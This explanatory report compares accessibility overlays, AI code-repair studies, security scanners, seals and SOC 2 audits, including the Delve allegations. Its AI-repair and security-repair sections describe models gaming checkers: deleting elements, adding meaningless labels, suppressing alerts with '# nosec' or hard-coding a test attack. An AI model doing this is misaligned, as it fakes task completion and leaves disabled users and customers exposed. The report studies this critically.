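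Repeat plaintiffs also complicate the comparison. Five law firms filed 62% of the 2024 suits, and one of the plaintiffs who sued in October 2026 had 117 earlier cases. When so few people choose the targets, their methods can affect the statistics as much as the condition of the websites does. One firm's share of the cases fell from 55% in September 2026 to 34% in October. If that firm was looking for overlays, which anyone can detect in a page's code, the national percentage could fall even if the products worked no better or worse than before.

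A plaintiff who files many suits may still have met real barriers. WebAIM's surveys found detectable WCAG failures on nearly all home pages, so a blind person who visits a hundred online shops could easily meet barriers at most of them. Since most screen reader users rarely complain to a website's owner, a repeat plaintiff may also be the first person to tell a shop that its checkout doesn't work.

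New York judges have nevertheless begun to examine such plaintiffs more closely. Egan and Vu (2025) describe a case in which the judge ordered an exchange of evidence and a hearing on whether the plaintiff had standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring the suit. A court that dismisses a case for lack of standing does not decide whether the website is accessible, and later customers will still face any barriers in the checkout.

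## Do AI models that rewrite the code do better than overlays?

AI models that rewrite the code probably do better than overlays, at least at removing the faults that checkers report. An overlay patches each visitor's copy of a page, while an AI coding tool can edit the website's own files, so its repairs remain after the subscription ends. In the largest recent test on real projects, one such tool removed more than three quarters of the violations a checker found. But researchers have mostly judged these tools by checkers, and none of the main studies asked disabled people to use the repaired pages.

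### The repair loop

Most of the tools follow the same steps. A checker lists the violations on a page, a language model proposes new code, and the checker runs again. The loop ends when the checker has nothing left to report or the budget runs out. In Python it looks roughly like this:

```python
alerts = check(page)
while alerts and budget > 0:
    candidate = model_repair(page, alerts)
    remaining = check(candidate)
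    if len(remaining) < len(alerts):
        page, alerts = candidate, remaining
    budget -= 1
```

The checker determines what the model works on, which edits survive and when the work is finished. Nothing in the loop tests whether a customer can order anything. Any edit that lowers the count is a success, even if it deletes an unlabelled button instead of labelling it. (AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the task.)

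AI models that rewrite code sometimes delete elements instead of repairing them. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) compares its own repair system with three simpler ways of prompting a model to fix HTML. The simpler methods often removed the problem elements, and a snippet with sixteen elements could come back with nine. These methods also fixed some poor colour contrast by turning the text and background black and white. The models may have dropped elements because the snippets were long, but a checker would still have scored the result as an improvement.

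The rule for keeping edits can also block useful ones. Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, built a loop that keeps a change to a page's styling only if the number of violations falls and no new type appears. The loop rejected all 126 deliberately harmful edits the researchers tested, but it also rejected every edit to pages that had no violations, because the count could not fall any further. If a checker tests only whether alt text exists, a loop with this rule would reject an edit that replaces "image" with a good description.

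### A button that deletes an order

Suppose a furniture shop shows customers a table of their orders, with a bin icon at the end of each row:

```html
<tr>
  <td>Order 4471</td>
  <td>Oak desk, arriving Friday</td>
  <td>
    <button onclick="removeOrder(4471)"><svg><!-- bin --></svg></button>
  </td>
</tr>
```

A checker reports that the button has no name. This is the cheapest repair that satisfies it:

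```html
<button onclick="removeOrder(4471)" aria-label="button">
```

The alert disappears. A screen reader already announces each element's type, so a blind customer who used to hear "button" now hears "button, button". The customer still does not know what the button does, and could lose the desk by pressing it to find out.

A correct repair names the action and the order:

```html
<button onclick="removeOrder(4471)" aria-label="Delete order 4471">
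```

A good overlay could get some of the context for that label from the page. The icon suggests deletion, and the row gives the order number, which a screen reader user needs because a list of the page's buttons might otherwise contain "Delete" ten times. But an overlay cannot read the code on the shop's server, which may determine what `removeOrder` does. If the function stops the delivery and refunds the customer, the label should be "Cancel order 4471", but if it only hides an old order from the list, "Delete" would alarm the user needlessly.

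A tool that works on the source can look the function up. It can also put the label in the template that produces every row:

```jsx
aria-label={`Delete order ${order.number}`}
```

Fathallah and colleagues give a similar example from their system, which labelled a nameless button on a health website "Subscribe to Vitamin Newsletter". The label is good, but the repair also changed the button's class from `subscribe-button` to `subscribe`. On a live site, a style sheet or script that relied on the old class name would no longer match the button, and an accessibility checker would probably not detect the problem.

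### Three tests of AI repair

AccessGuru combines the axe checker with a language model that looks for problems of meaning, such as vague alt text. *A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that edits the source files of a whole project. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Kimi K2.5 on 308 HTML files, both with a single request per file and with a loop of up to three attempts.

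| Study | Test material and model | Result | Judge of success | Damage measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathallah and colleagues | 305 violations from real pages, GPT-4 | Severity score down 84% on 250 of them; 53 of the other 55 fixed | axe for the 250; two experienced web developers for the 55 | New violations in each snippet, but not damage to the whole page |
| Huang and colleagues | 8,886 violations in 60 open-source projects, o4-mini | 76.8% fewer violations | IBM's checker, plus the researchers' audit of ten projects | New violations; layout and function in the audit |
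| Oyelayo and colleagues | 308 HTML files, Kimi K2.5 | 80.2% of files improved, about a quarter fully fixed | axe | New violations and changes to page structure, but not function |

AccessGuru gives each violation a severity from 1 to 5. If the model's first attempt does not bring the score to zero, the system prompts it once more with the remaining violations and keeps the version with the lowest score. The second attempt raised the average reduction from 72% to 84%. The system can keep a version that introduces new violations, since two minor ones with severities of 1 and 2 score better than one with a severity of 4.

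The 55 violations that needed judgement are the more interesting part of the test, because a person decided whether the new wording was good. The model did worst at matching human developers' wording on links. It could not open the file behind "Click here", so it could not tell that the link led to a quarterly report. AccessGuru also repairs each snippet separately and does not put the pieces back into a working page, so its results don't show whether 20 good repairs would work together.

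When Oyelayo and colleagues used a model to repair complete files, the average number of violations per file fell from 3.98 to 1.68, but about 30% of the repairs noticeably changed the page's structure. On one page from the news site Ars Technica, violations rose from 17 to 24. In some repairs, the model hid a section from screen readers but left its buttons reachable by keyboard, so a blind visitor could land on a control that the screen reader does not announce.

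Part of the explanation may be that the researchers removed scripts and style sheets before giving the model each page. This saved space, but it also removed much of the information about what buttons did and what colour the text was. The model might produce better repairs if it were given the complete source.

The loop barely helped in this study. About 67% of files passed validation on the first attempt and 2% on the second, while 31% still failed after all three. The extra attempts raised the cost from $4.92 to $7.50. AccessGuru did gain from a second attempt, perhaps because its feedback described what was wrong with one small snippet, while the Kimi loop gave more general feedback about a whole file. The researchers suggest that pointing to the exact faulty element might have made the retries more useful.

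### Repairing a whole project

A11YRepair avoids some of these problems by grouping violations that have the same cause. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model repaired three unlabelled icons one at a time. It added names to two of the icons, then changed the shared component to name the third. The last repair conflicted with the earlier ones and left elements whose hidden name differed from their visible text. People who control a computer by voice say the text they see, so the mismatch can make a command fail.

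Across the 60 projects, A11YRepair introduced 679 new violations, which are already accounted for in the 76.8% figure. The strongest alternative, which repaired violations one by one, achieved 60.1%, introduced 2,387 new violations and cost three times as much. A11YRepair cost about $160, or roughly two cents per violation.

On a smaller set of ten projects, the researchers ran three rounds of repair and audited the results by hand. They accepted 2,433 of the checker's 2,622 original alerts as genuine and found that the tool had resolved 88.6% of them. They also looked for damage the checker had missed and found only six cases. Five were contrast repairs that changed meaningful colours, such as the shade that shows which menu item the pointer is on, and the sixth altered some spacing. This is the best evidence in the three studies that AI repair need not break a page. However, the researchers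 were auditing their own tool, and they started from the violations the checker had found, which would not include a date picker that trapped the keyboard without triggering an alert.

Outside developers also merged 61 of the tool's patches, including some into projects from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. A merged patch shows that a maintainer was willing to take responsibility for the change, which a checker can't show, but the maintainer may never have used a screen reader. One project rejected a contrast repair because its developer preferred the fainter text.

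### Repairing pages that already work

Few studies test whether a repair tool harms a page that was already fine. Wanscher and colleagues did, using ten commercial websites with obvious faults and ten sites with a good reputation for accessibility, such as gov.uk. They gave six small AI models each site's style rules and asked for improvements. The models ran locally, as they would for a visitor who wanted to keep their browsing private. One model never produced usable code. In 100 trials, the other five improved the page 24 times and made it worse 20 times. On the accessible sites, they improved it 14 times and made it worse 14 times.

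One researcher scored every page by hand against 18 properties, such as text size and contrast. The models did well on changes that needed only one rule, such as enlarging all the text. They did badly on contrast because they saw only the rules and had to guess which text would appear on which background. Much larger models that can look at the page would probably do better, but the result is still a warning for any company that plans to run an AI repair tool over its whole website, including pages that customers can already use.

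### When a developer asks an assistant for help

Many AI repairs will come from ordinary developers using a coding assistant, not from a dedicated tool. In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers, nearly all of them students, tasks on the open-source code of two websites: a BBC News site and the site for Kubernetes, a system for running software. The tasks, such as adding a contact form, required accessible code but did not mention accessibility. Each developer used the assistant GitHub Copilot on one site and worked without it on the other.

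None of the developers asked Copilot for accessible code, not even the two who knew about WCAG, and having Copilot made no significant difference to how accessible their work was. When developers asked it to label images, Copilot supplied code with a placeholder and a note to fill in the description. They pasted the code and ignored the note. Some submitted informative pictures with empty alt text, which a checker accepts because empty alt text marks an image as decorative.

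The researchers then built CodeA11y, an extension that instructs the model to write accessible code by default, passes it a checker's alerts and reminds the developer to finish anything the model left incomplete. They tested it with 20 more developers and rated the results from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good):

| Task | Average with Copilot | Average with CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on form fields | 0.5 | 1.5 |
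| Contrast of buttons | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Alt text | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Text of links | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The improvement in form labels is convincing. The gains in contrast and alt text are less certain, because each average is based on about ten developers and the gains would fall just short of significance in a two-sided test.

Half the developers who used CodeA11y still wrote uninformative alt text, though none left it empty. A blind visitor would hear a useless word instead of nothing, and a basic checker would pass either version. Many developers had stopped reading the reminders and just closed them. One remembered the hints about alt text and added, "But I don't think I implemented that." Today's assistants are much more capable than the GPT-4o model behind CodeA11y and could write most of these descriptions themselves, but the developer would still have to notice when one was wrong.

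### Generated alt text

An AI model with a person checking its work can write better image descriptions than people write alone. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), experts in human–computer interaction preferred descriptions of research-paper figures that people had written with AI to those written without it, on all five measures, including accuracy and completeness. The standard to beat was low, because the human-only descriptions had not met the experts' expectations. It is probably low on most websites too, where the alternative to a generated description is often no description.

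A description can be accurate and still useless. One model that Fathallah and colleagues tested described the logo of HTML5, the web's main coding language, as "an orange and white SVG graphic". A sighted reviewer comparing the text with the picture would find nothing false.

*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) uses a more demanding test. A model describes images that blind or low-vision people have asked real questions about, without seeing the questions, and is judged on whether its descriptions answer them. A restaurant could do something similar with the questions blind customers ask about its menu. The description "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" would fail if a customer asked which dish was the steak.

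### Automatic PDF tagging

PDFs present a similar problem on a larger scale, because a city may have thousands of them. A PDF mainly records where each piece of text goes on the page. Tags add the structure a screen reader needs, such as headings, table cells and reading order. If a tagging program reads straight across a two-column page, a blind resident hears half a sentence from the left column followed by half of another from the right. A checker that looks only for tags would still pass the page, because every piece of text has one.

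In the American Planning Association's *The Digital Accessibility Time Bomb*, the planner Ivis García and the web developer Jason Holt warned in March 2026 that "Automated tagging produces documents that pass automated checkers but fail actual users." They suggested this as a talking point for planners who need to persuade their managers, and the article gives no data for it.

The closest test is a 2026 study of iTagPDF, a tagging system by Mowar, Steinfeld and Bigham, three of the researchers behind CodeA11y. According to A11y Paradise's *iTagPDF*, a summary of the study, the system correctly identified the type of about 96% of the text segments in 40 academic papers and scored about 97% on reading order. These are good results, and they count against the idea that automatic tagging must fail. However, the papers contained over 10,000 segments, or about 250 each, so an average paper would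 still have around ten with the wrong tag. An error in a footnote hardly matters, but one in the header of a results table could make the numbers below it impossible to follow.

iTagPDF also has an advantage that many offices lack. The CHI 2026 map's *iTagPDF*, a review of the paper, points out that the system depends heavily on having the file from which the author made the PDF. That file often still contains the structure that the PDF has lost, just as a website's source contains information that an overlay can only guess. A planning department with a scanned zoning map from 1998 has no such file.

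The study does not settle the planners' claim, because it measured tags instead of having people read documents that a checker had passed. The mechanism they describe is plausible, since even Acrobat's built-in checker leaves reading order for a person to assess, but how often it happens is unknown. Adobe sells both automatic tagging and an automatic PDF checker. It supplies a report with each tagged file that lists any content needing further review, but an office that looks only at the checker's result could easily skip that list. García and Holt recommend that contracts require screen-reader tests before the city accepts a document, and that suppliers hand over the original files.

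### The case for repairing the source

AI repair avoids many of the complaints about overlays. It doesn't add a second voice or take over shortcut keys, because the visitor receives an ordinary page. A repair to a shared component also reaches every site that uses it. Huang and colleagues traced a fault in Ant Design, a popular set of interface components, to software from another project. They fixed it there, and that project's developers merged the patch.

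AI repair also has the better figures, although none of these studies compared it directly with an overlay. AudioEye's automation would repair about 29% of all issues if it detected 57% of them, as axe-core did for Deque. On the same assumption, A11YRepair would repair about 44%, given its 76.8% repair rate (0.57 × 0.768). The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different checkers and websites, and both measure faults in the code, not whether customers can complete tasks. It still suggests that a company with access to its own source code would do better to repair it than to use an overlay.

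Newer models help, but perhaps less than one might expect. On the ten projects in the smaller set, A11YRepair resolved 60% of violations with GPT-4.1 mini, 78% with o4-mini, and nearly 81% with both Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. However, Kimi introduced 322 new violations and Gemini 125, a difference that a buyer comparing only the share of violations resolved would miss.

A better model inside the same loop still stops once the checker finds no more errors. The obvious improvement is to replace the checker with an AI agent that operates the page, which could discover that pressing Enter on the bin icon does nothing. Zhong and colleagues caution that general-purpose agents are still unreliable at this, and cite research by Santana and colleagues showing that completing a task on a website and judging its accessibility are different abilities. An agent might order the desk by clicking on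 things a blind customer could not find.

The strongest advantage of AI repair is that a developer can review each proposed change before it goes live and reject, for example, a label that reads "button". An overlay's guesses appear in the visitor's browser without anyone at the shop having read them. But review protects customers only if the reviewer knows what to look for, and most of the developers in the CodeA11y studies did not. A small florist may have no developer, or may use a website builder that does not let it edit the code. Useful repairs would then have to come from the company that owns the template.

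## Does a passed security scan or audit mean that customers are protected?

A passed scan or audit is weak evidence that customers are protected. In a test published in 2019, researchers gave a deliberately flawed online shop to six payment-card scanning services, and all six eventually certified it with serious flaws still in place. Stricter certification seems to go with safer products, so a certificate can have some value. Third parties rely more heavily on a security pass than on an accessibility score. For example, a bank may require a pass before it lets a shop take cards.

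### What scanners can and cannot see

An external vulnerability scanner tests a website over the internet, as an outside attacker would. It checks which services respond, identifies their software, and compares the versions with a list of known flaws. It also follows the site's links and submits unusual values to its forms to see whether any response reveals a flaw.

Static analysis reads the source code without running it. The analyser traces where data can flow, and it raises an alert if something a visitor typed can reach a sensitive operation without a safety step on the way. These two lines from a shop's login page should trigger one:

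```python
email = request.form["email"]
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

The second line builds a database command by pasting in the visitor's text. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets an attacker type text that the database treats as part of the command, which may expose every customer's record. A static analyser can follow `email` from the form to the database, while an external scanner has to detect the flaw indirectly from the login page's responses.

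Both tools struggle with access rights. Suppose the furniture shop shows customers their orders with this code:

```python
@app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>")
@login_required
def show_order(order_id):
    order = db.get_order(order_id)
    return render_template("order.html", order=order)
```

A customer looking at order 4471 can change the number in the address to 4472 and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. The code contains no dangerous command for an analyser to report. A scanner that signs in and opens order 4472 sees an ordinary order page. Neither tool knows whose order it is, so neither misses the line that should be there:

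```python
    if order.customer_id != current_user.id: abort(404)
```

Flaws in business logic are similar. If a shop accepts the same discount code twice, or pays a refund when someone orders a quantity of minus one, the software is running as written. An AI agent could find some of these flaws by opening two accounts and trying to read one customer's orders from the other. It would still need the shop's rules, such as whether warehouse staff may see every order.

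As a rough guide, the two methods compare like this:

| Flaw | External scan | Static analysis of the shop's code |
|---|---|---|
| Database open to the internet | Usually finds it | Usually misses it |
| Outdated server software | Often finds it | Usually misses it |
| SQL injection | Sometimes finds it | Often finds it |
| Card numbers stored unencrypted | Cannot see it | Sometimes finds it |
| One customer can open another's order | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

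Security scans can also miss credentials in scripts from other companies. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) explains that these scripts can carry credentials, such as keys to online services, into every website that loads them. A scanner that reads only the shop's own code can't report them. An earlier study cited in the paper traced 16% of verified credential exposures to third-party scripts, and 24% for keys to OpenAI and to the messaging company Twilio. Many such keys are public by design and do little harm if the company behind them limits their use, but the shop does not control those limits.

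### Repairs that only quiet the scanner

A security repair can clear an alert without removing the flaw, just as an accessibility repair can. The proper repair for the login page sends the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as a command:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?", [email])
```

Two worse edits can also produce a clean result. Many analysers let developers mark a line as safe. Bandit, an analyser for Python, accepts the comment `# nosec`, which hides the alert and leaves the flaw where it was. A patch can also block only the attack that the shop's tests happen to use:

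```python
if email == "' OR '1'='1":
    abort(400)
```

The test now passes, but a slightly different attack still works.

An AI tool that edits in a loop, as many accessibility repair tools do, could accept any of these edits. Current models can produce the standard repair for common flaws such as SQL injection. The risk is probably greater with a broken access rule, where a couple of tests may be the only description of what the code should do. A better check would use attacks the tool had no access to and confirm that customers can still sign in.

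### A shop with 35 flaws

The best test of certifying scanners comes from the payment-card industry. An alliance of card brands maintains a Data Security Standard, whose 12 requirements range from encryption to staff policies. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), merchants show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire about themselves every quarter and having an approved company scan their systems from outside. They may also need an on-site audit, but only if they handle more than about a million card transactions a year, so most online shops qualify with just the questionnaire and the remote scan.

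To test the scans, the researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart from OpenCart, software that real merchants use. They planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the standard required merchants to fix 26 of those. The six that a scanner could not detect from outside concerned stored data, such as card numbers and administrators' passwords kept as plain text.

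The researchers ordered a scan with every flaw in place. They then repaired only what the scanning service insisted on, ordered another scan, and continued until the shop passed. This shows both what each service could detect and what it was willing to certify:

| Service | Price | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
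| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

Scanner 2 did best, but the shop it certified still sent login details over an unencrypted connection, allowed unlimited guesses at passwords and had SQL injection flaws in two login forms. In total, 13 of the original 35 flaws remained, including six storage flaws that no external scan could detect. The certified shop would have stored a customer's card number as plain text.

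Price was a poor guide to a scanner's quality. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology and produced the same results at a sixth of the price. Scanner 5 found one fewer flaw than Scanner 1 but left the shop safer because it required more repairs.

Several services found serious flaws and passed the shop anyway. All six detected that its database was open to the internet, which should have meant an automatic failure under the industry's scanning guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a repair. The other four had already found the problem, so better detection would not have helped. The researchers concluded that five of the six services broke the guidelines by letting such flaws through.

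The scans were weakest on flaws in the shop's own software. Scanner 2 found two of the eight and the other services found none. Yet they had each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many with the kind of unusual input that can reveal SQL injection. Four general website scanners then looked for the flaws the card scanners had missed. ZAP found one of the two SQL injection flaws and w3af found the unencrypted login. The other two, both commercial, found none of them.

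Scanner 2 also reported an SQL injection that did not exist. OpenCart stores the details of the current page when a customer changes currency, and the scanner wrongly treated the stored text as a sign that its attack had worked. The researchers had to change harmless code to get the certificate. A real shop would have paid a developer to do the same, with no benefit to its customers.

Six services are a small sample of an industry that had 97 approved vendors in April 2019. Scanners may have improved in the years since then, and the planted flaws may not be typical of real shops. The study remains useful because few others follow a product until it passes and then count the remaining flaws. Other researchers may find it hard to publish a replication, since some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results. Rahaman and colleagues do not name the services for the same reason.

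### Live shops

In May 2019 Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 light tests on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made the site non-compliant, and 43% had two or more. Their tool appears to have been accurate, since it raised only one false alarm on a sample of 100 sites.

The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a security scan because banks require it, but some banks may not have enforced the rule. The study therefore does not show that all the sites had passed.

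The 86% also sounds more alarming than it is. The most common of these flaws, on 63% of the sites, was loading another company's script without an integrity check, which makes the browser refuse the file if someone has altered it. A thief could exploit the gap only by first getting malicious code into that company's script. (Shops that use an accessibility overlay would find it hard to add such a check, because the vendor changes the script whenever it updates the product.) More immediate dangers were less common:

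| Flaw | Share of the 1,203 sites |
|---|---|
| Sensitive pages available without encryption | 14% |
| Remote-login software with known vulnerabilities | 9% |
| Database reachable from the internet | 5% |
| Database with its default password | 0% |

### Security seals

Some scanning companies also sell seals, small badges that websites display to assure shoppers that they are safe. In 2014, Van Goethem and colleagues examined the companies that issue these seals and found that they had certified obviously insecure websites. The seals could even help attackers. If a seal disappeared when a site failed its scan, anyone watching could infer that the site probably had a flaw.

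ControlScan began selling privacy and security seals in about October 2005. When a shopper clicked on one, a window opened that named the website and described how ControlScan had verified its protections, according to the FTC's complaint (2010). The seals also carried the current date. But the FTC alleged that ControlScan did "little or no verification" of many protections, according to the law firm Olshan's summary of the case. ControlScan did not review any site daily, and it reviewed some less than once a week. Under the settlement, it had to ask its customers to take down the misleading seals. The FTC (2010) announced that ControlScan's founder had separately agreed to give up $102,000.

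The privacy seal company TRUSTe faced a similar complaint. It had promised to recertify its customers every year, but the FTC (2015) alleged that it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

The services in the BuggyCart test did scan the shop, whereas the FTC accused ControlScan and TRUSTe of describing checks that had not taken place. A shopper cannot tell from a seal whether the check was weak or never happened.

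A seal or certificate can still carry some information if its requirements are strict. *sec-certs* (2023) analysed more than 25 years of certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing product security. The testing laboratories have a conflict of interest because they are paid by the companies whose products they judge. Even so, for most types of requirement, stricter standards went with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation. Careful manufacturers may be more willing to attempt a strict certificate, and a cheap seal may appeal most to websites with something to hide.

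### What a SOC 2 audit should involve

Software companies that sell to other businesses usually need a SOC 2 report more than a seal. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue one, as the accounting commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, explains. The work should go roughly in this order:

1. The company describes its system and lists its controls, for example that it deletes a customer's data when the contract ends.
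2. The auditor, who must be independent of the company, designs a test of each control.
3. The auditor examines evidence, such as deletion records for a sample of former customers.
4. The auditor writes down the result of each test and gives an overall opinion.

A Type I report covers only the design of the controls, and the fuller type is called Type II.

Software can do much of the clerical work of an audit, such as collecting settings from a company's cloud accounts, reminding staff to finish their training and organizing the evidence. Standard wording is not a problem in itself, since many small software companies need the same controls. But an auditor cannot know the result of a test before seeing the evidence, and a company that sells compliance software should not decide whether its own customers pass.

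### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a startup that sells compliance automation. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and it joined the accelerator Y Combinator. It was valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. Some of them process health records.

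In late December 2025, several hundred customers received an anonymous email claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet of draft audit reports open to the public, and that the drafts showed Delve writing reports that auditors were supposed to write. The following March, a former customer using the name DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), a long analysis of the leaked files.

DeepDelver describes buying a SOC 2 package for $6,000 after an opening offer of $15,000. The salespeople promised that the company would need to do only about ten hours of work. The software supplied ready-made policies, risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that DeepDelver says never happened. It also produced a public "trust page" listing security measures before the company had done any work. The page mentioned a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, although the company had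 only had an automated vulnerability scan.

DeepDelver found that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak included the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. One shared sentence does not establish that the whole reports were nearly identical, and shared wording in a description of controls could have an innocent explanation.

The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, so an auditor should have tested whether the controls worked. DeepDelver says all 259 gave the same results, including that nobody could test certain controls because the event that would trigger them had not occurred. For instance, every report stated that the customer had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period.

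That would be an unlikely coincidence. If each company had a 95% chance of going through the period without such a change, the chance of all 259 doing so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. Even at 99% each, it would be only about 7%. All 259 reports also stated that no customer had left, and all omitted the same word from their conclusion about security incidents. For the control on buying cybersecurity insurance, each report gave a conclusion about cyber incidents, which does not show whether the company had insurance.

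DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that some of the drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion before the customer had supplied a company description or a signature. Other rows in the spreadsheet contained random typing such as "sdf", and the same letters appeared in finished-looking drafts, which suggests that a program had filled in a template.

### Delve's reply

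Delve denies faking reports or evidence. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* explains that auditors review a customer's evidence through a dashboard, test the controls independently and issue the final report. In a second statement, Delve adds that it does not "sign audit reports or certifications". The two accounts differ on these points:

| Question | DeepDelver | Delve |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided the results? | Delve wrote them before any auditor saw evidence | Independent auditors tested the controls and issued the reports |
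| Why are the reports so similar? | Delve generated them from its own template | Customers use standard controls, and auditors supply the templates |
| What were the ready-made board minutes? | Fake evidence | A starting point for customers to edit |
| How did the files get out? | Delve left them open to the public | An attacker posing as a customer took them |

DeepDelver's main accusation is that Delve wrote the conclusions and auditors then signed them. Delve says that it never signs reports, which may well be true but doesn't answer that accusation. Delve also confirms that customers receive a draft report to edit, and says that auditors provide the templates. These statements don't establish who put a favourable opinion into a draft before the customer had described its system.

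A draft with placeholder results would be harmless if the auditor later replaced them with real ones. DeepDelver reports comparing drafts with the signed reports of several customers. In the examples shown, the only difference in the text was a digital signature. This is the most important comparison in the article, but it covers far fewer reports than the counts of 493 and 259. It also can't rule out that an auditor did the tests and agreed with every word of the draft. The auditors' working papers should show whether the tests were done, but they are not public.

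DeepDelver is anonymous and clearly angry with Delve. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when these led to false answers to a customer's security questions. That gives DeepDelver a motive to blame Delve, though such an embarrassing admission is less likely to be invented. The counts of repeated sentences depend less on DeepDelver's honesty, because the article linked to the leaked files so that readers could check the counts.

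Delve changed its tone in April 2026, when Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had "moved quickly to scale" and fallen short of its own standard. Delve said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering every active customer a free new audit and penetration test, and "halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows". None of this is an admission of fraud, though the last measure implies that such automation existed.

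The same statement blames a targeted cyberattack, saying that someone bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Kaushik told customers in December that human error had made a document public, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces. Both accounts could be true if an attacker copied a file that Delve had left publicly accessible. How the files leaked matters a great deal to the customers whose confidential information was in them, but has little bearing on whether the reports are accurate.

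Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory at about the same time. The Tech reported that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive says it asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Nobody has confirmed the message, and Captain Compliance sells compliance software. Even if the message is real, an accelerator can end a relationship without deciding whether an accusation is true.

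No regulator had publicly concluded that Delve committed fraud or issued invalid certificates, according to an undated summary by the audit firm CertPro (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have publicly ruled against the company on these allegations either.

### Why a security incident does not prove a false audit

LiteLLM, a Delve customer that makes software for connecting applications to AI models, had a malware incident shortly before the dispute reached its height. LiteLLM's technology chief then announced that the company would get a new certification through Delve's competitor Vanta and choose its own independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. The announcement shows that LiteLLM no longer wanted to rely on Delve, but the malware incident is weak evidence about the audit.

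Even a sound SOC 2 report covers only particular controls over a particular period. An attacker may get in after that period, through a system the audit did not cover, or past a control that was working as described. The retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013 while officially compliant with the card industry's standard. Rahaman and colleagues attribute that breach to insecure practices inside its network, which an external scan would not have tested.

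Suppose that 5% of companies with genuine audits have a serious incident each year, compared with 10% of companies with worthless ones. If one audit in ten is worthless, then among 1,000 companies we would expect:

| | Companies | Companies with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine audit | 900 | 45 |
| Worthless audit | 100 | 10 |

Of the 55 companies with an incident, 10 had a worthless audit. An incident therefore raises the probability that an audit was worthless from 10% to 18%, which is a reason to look more closely, but the audit was still probably genuine. Of the 100 companies with worthless audits, 90 had no incident that year, so a year without one is at most weak evidence of a good audit.

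The same caution applies to Mercor, a company that people have linked to the Delve affair. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* reports that Lisa Gill filed a class action in California on 1 April 2026 accusing Mercor of failing to maintain basic security protections. The article presents fraud by Delve as an established fact, but the defendant is Mercor. A ruling that Mercor had poor security would not by itself prove that Delve or an auditor had falsified a report.

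The free new audits could provide much better evidence of how reliable the first reports were if independent auditors tested the same controls and published how many of the original conclusions they would reverse. Auditors would have to look for records from the original period, such as evidence that a board meeting took place, because customers may have improved their security since the allegations appeared, or met a control in 2025 and let it lapse by 2026.

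IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may extend beyond Delve and its auditors to companies that relied on flawed certifications. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) points to the gap between what a SOC 2 report says and what happens inside a supplier. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers ticked a box without ever opening the report or the trust page. The stricter customers' questions did more to protect their data than the report had. They asked to see the penetration test, and the supplier lost several deals because it could not satisfy their security reviews.

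### New guidance for people who review auditors

American accounting firms periodically have their work checked by other accountants, a system called peer review. In May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued an alert on how reviewers should examine SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, as warning that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without using the professional judgement that standards require.

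According to the alert, identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures are a warning sign that the auditor did not adapt the work to each client. An audit with this fault does not meet professional standards, and reviewers should classify it as "nonconforming". They should also ask how the audit firm uses outside software and whether the firm could realistically have done the work in the time it took.

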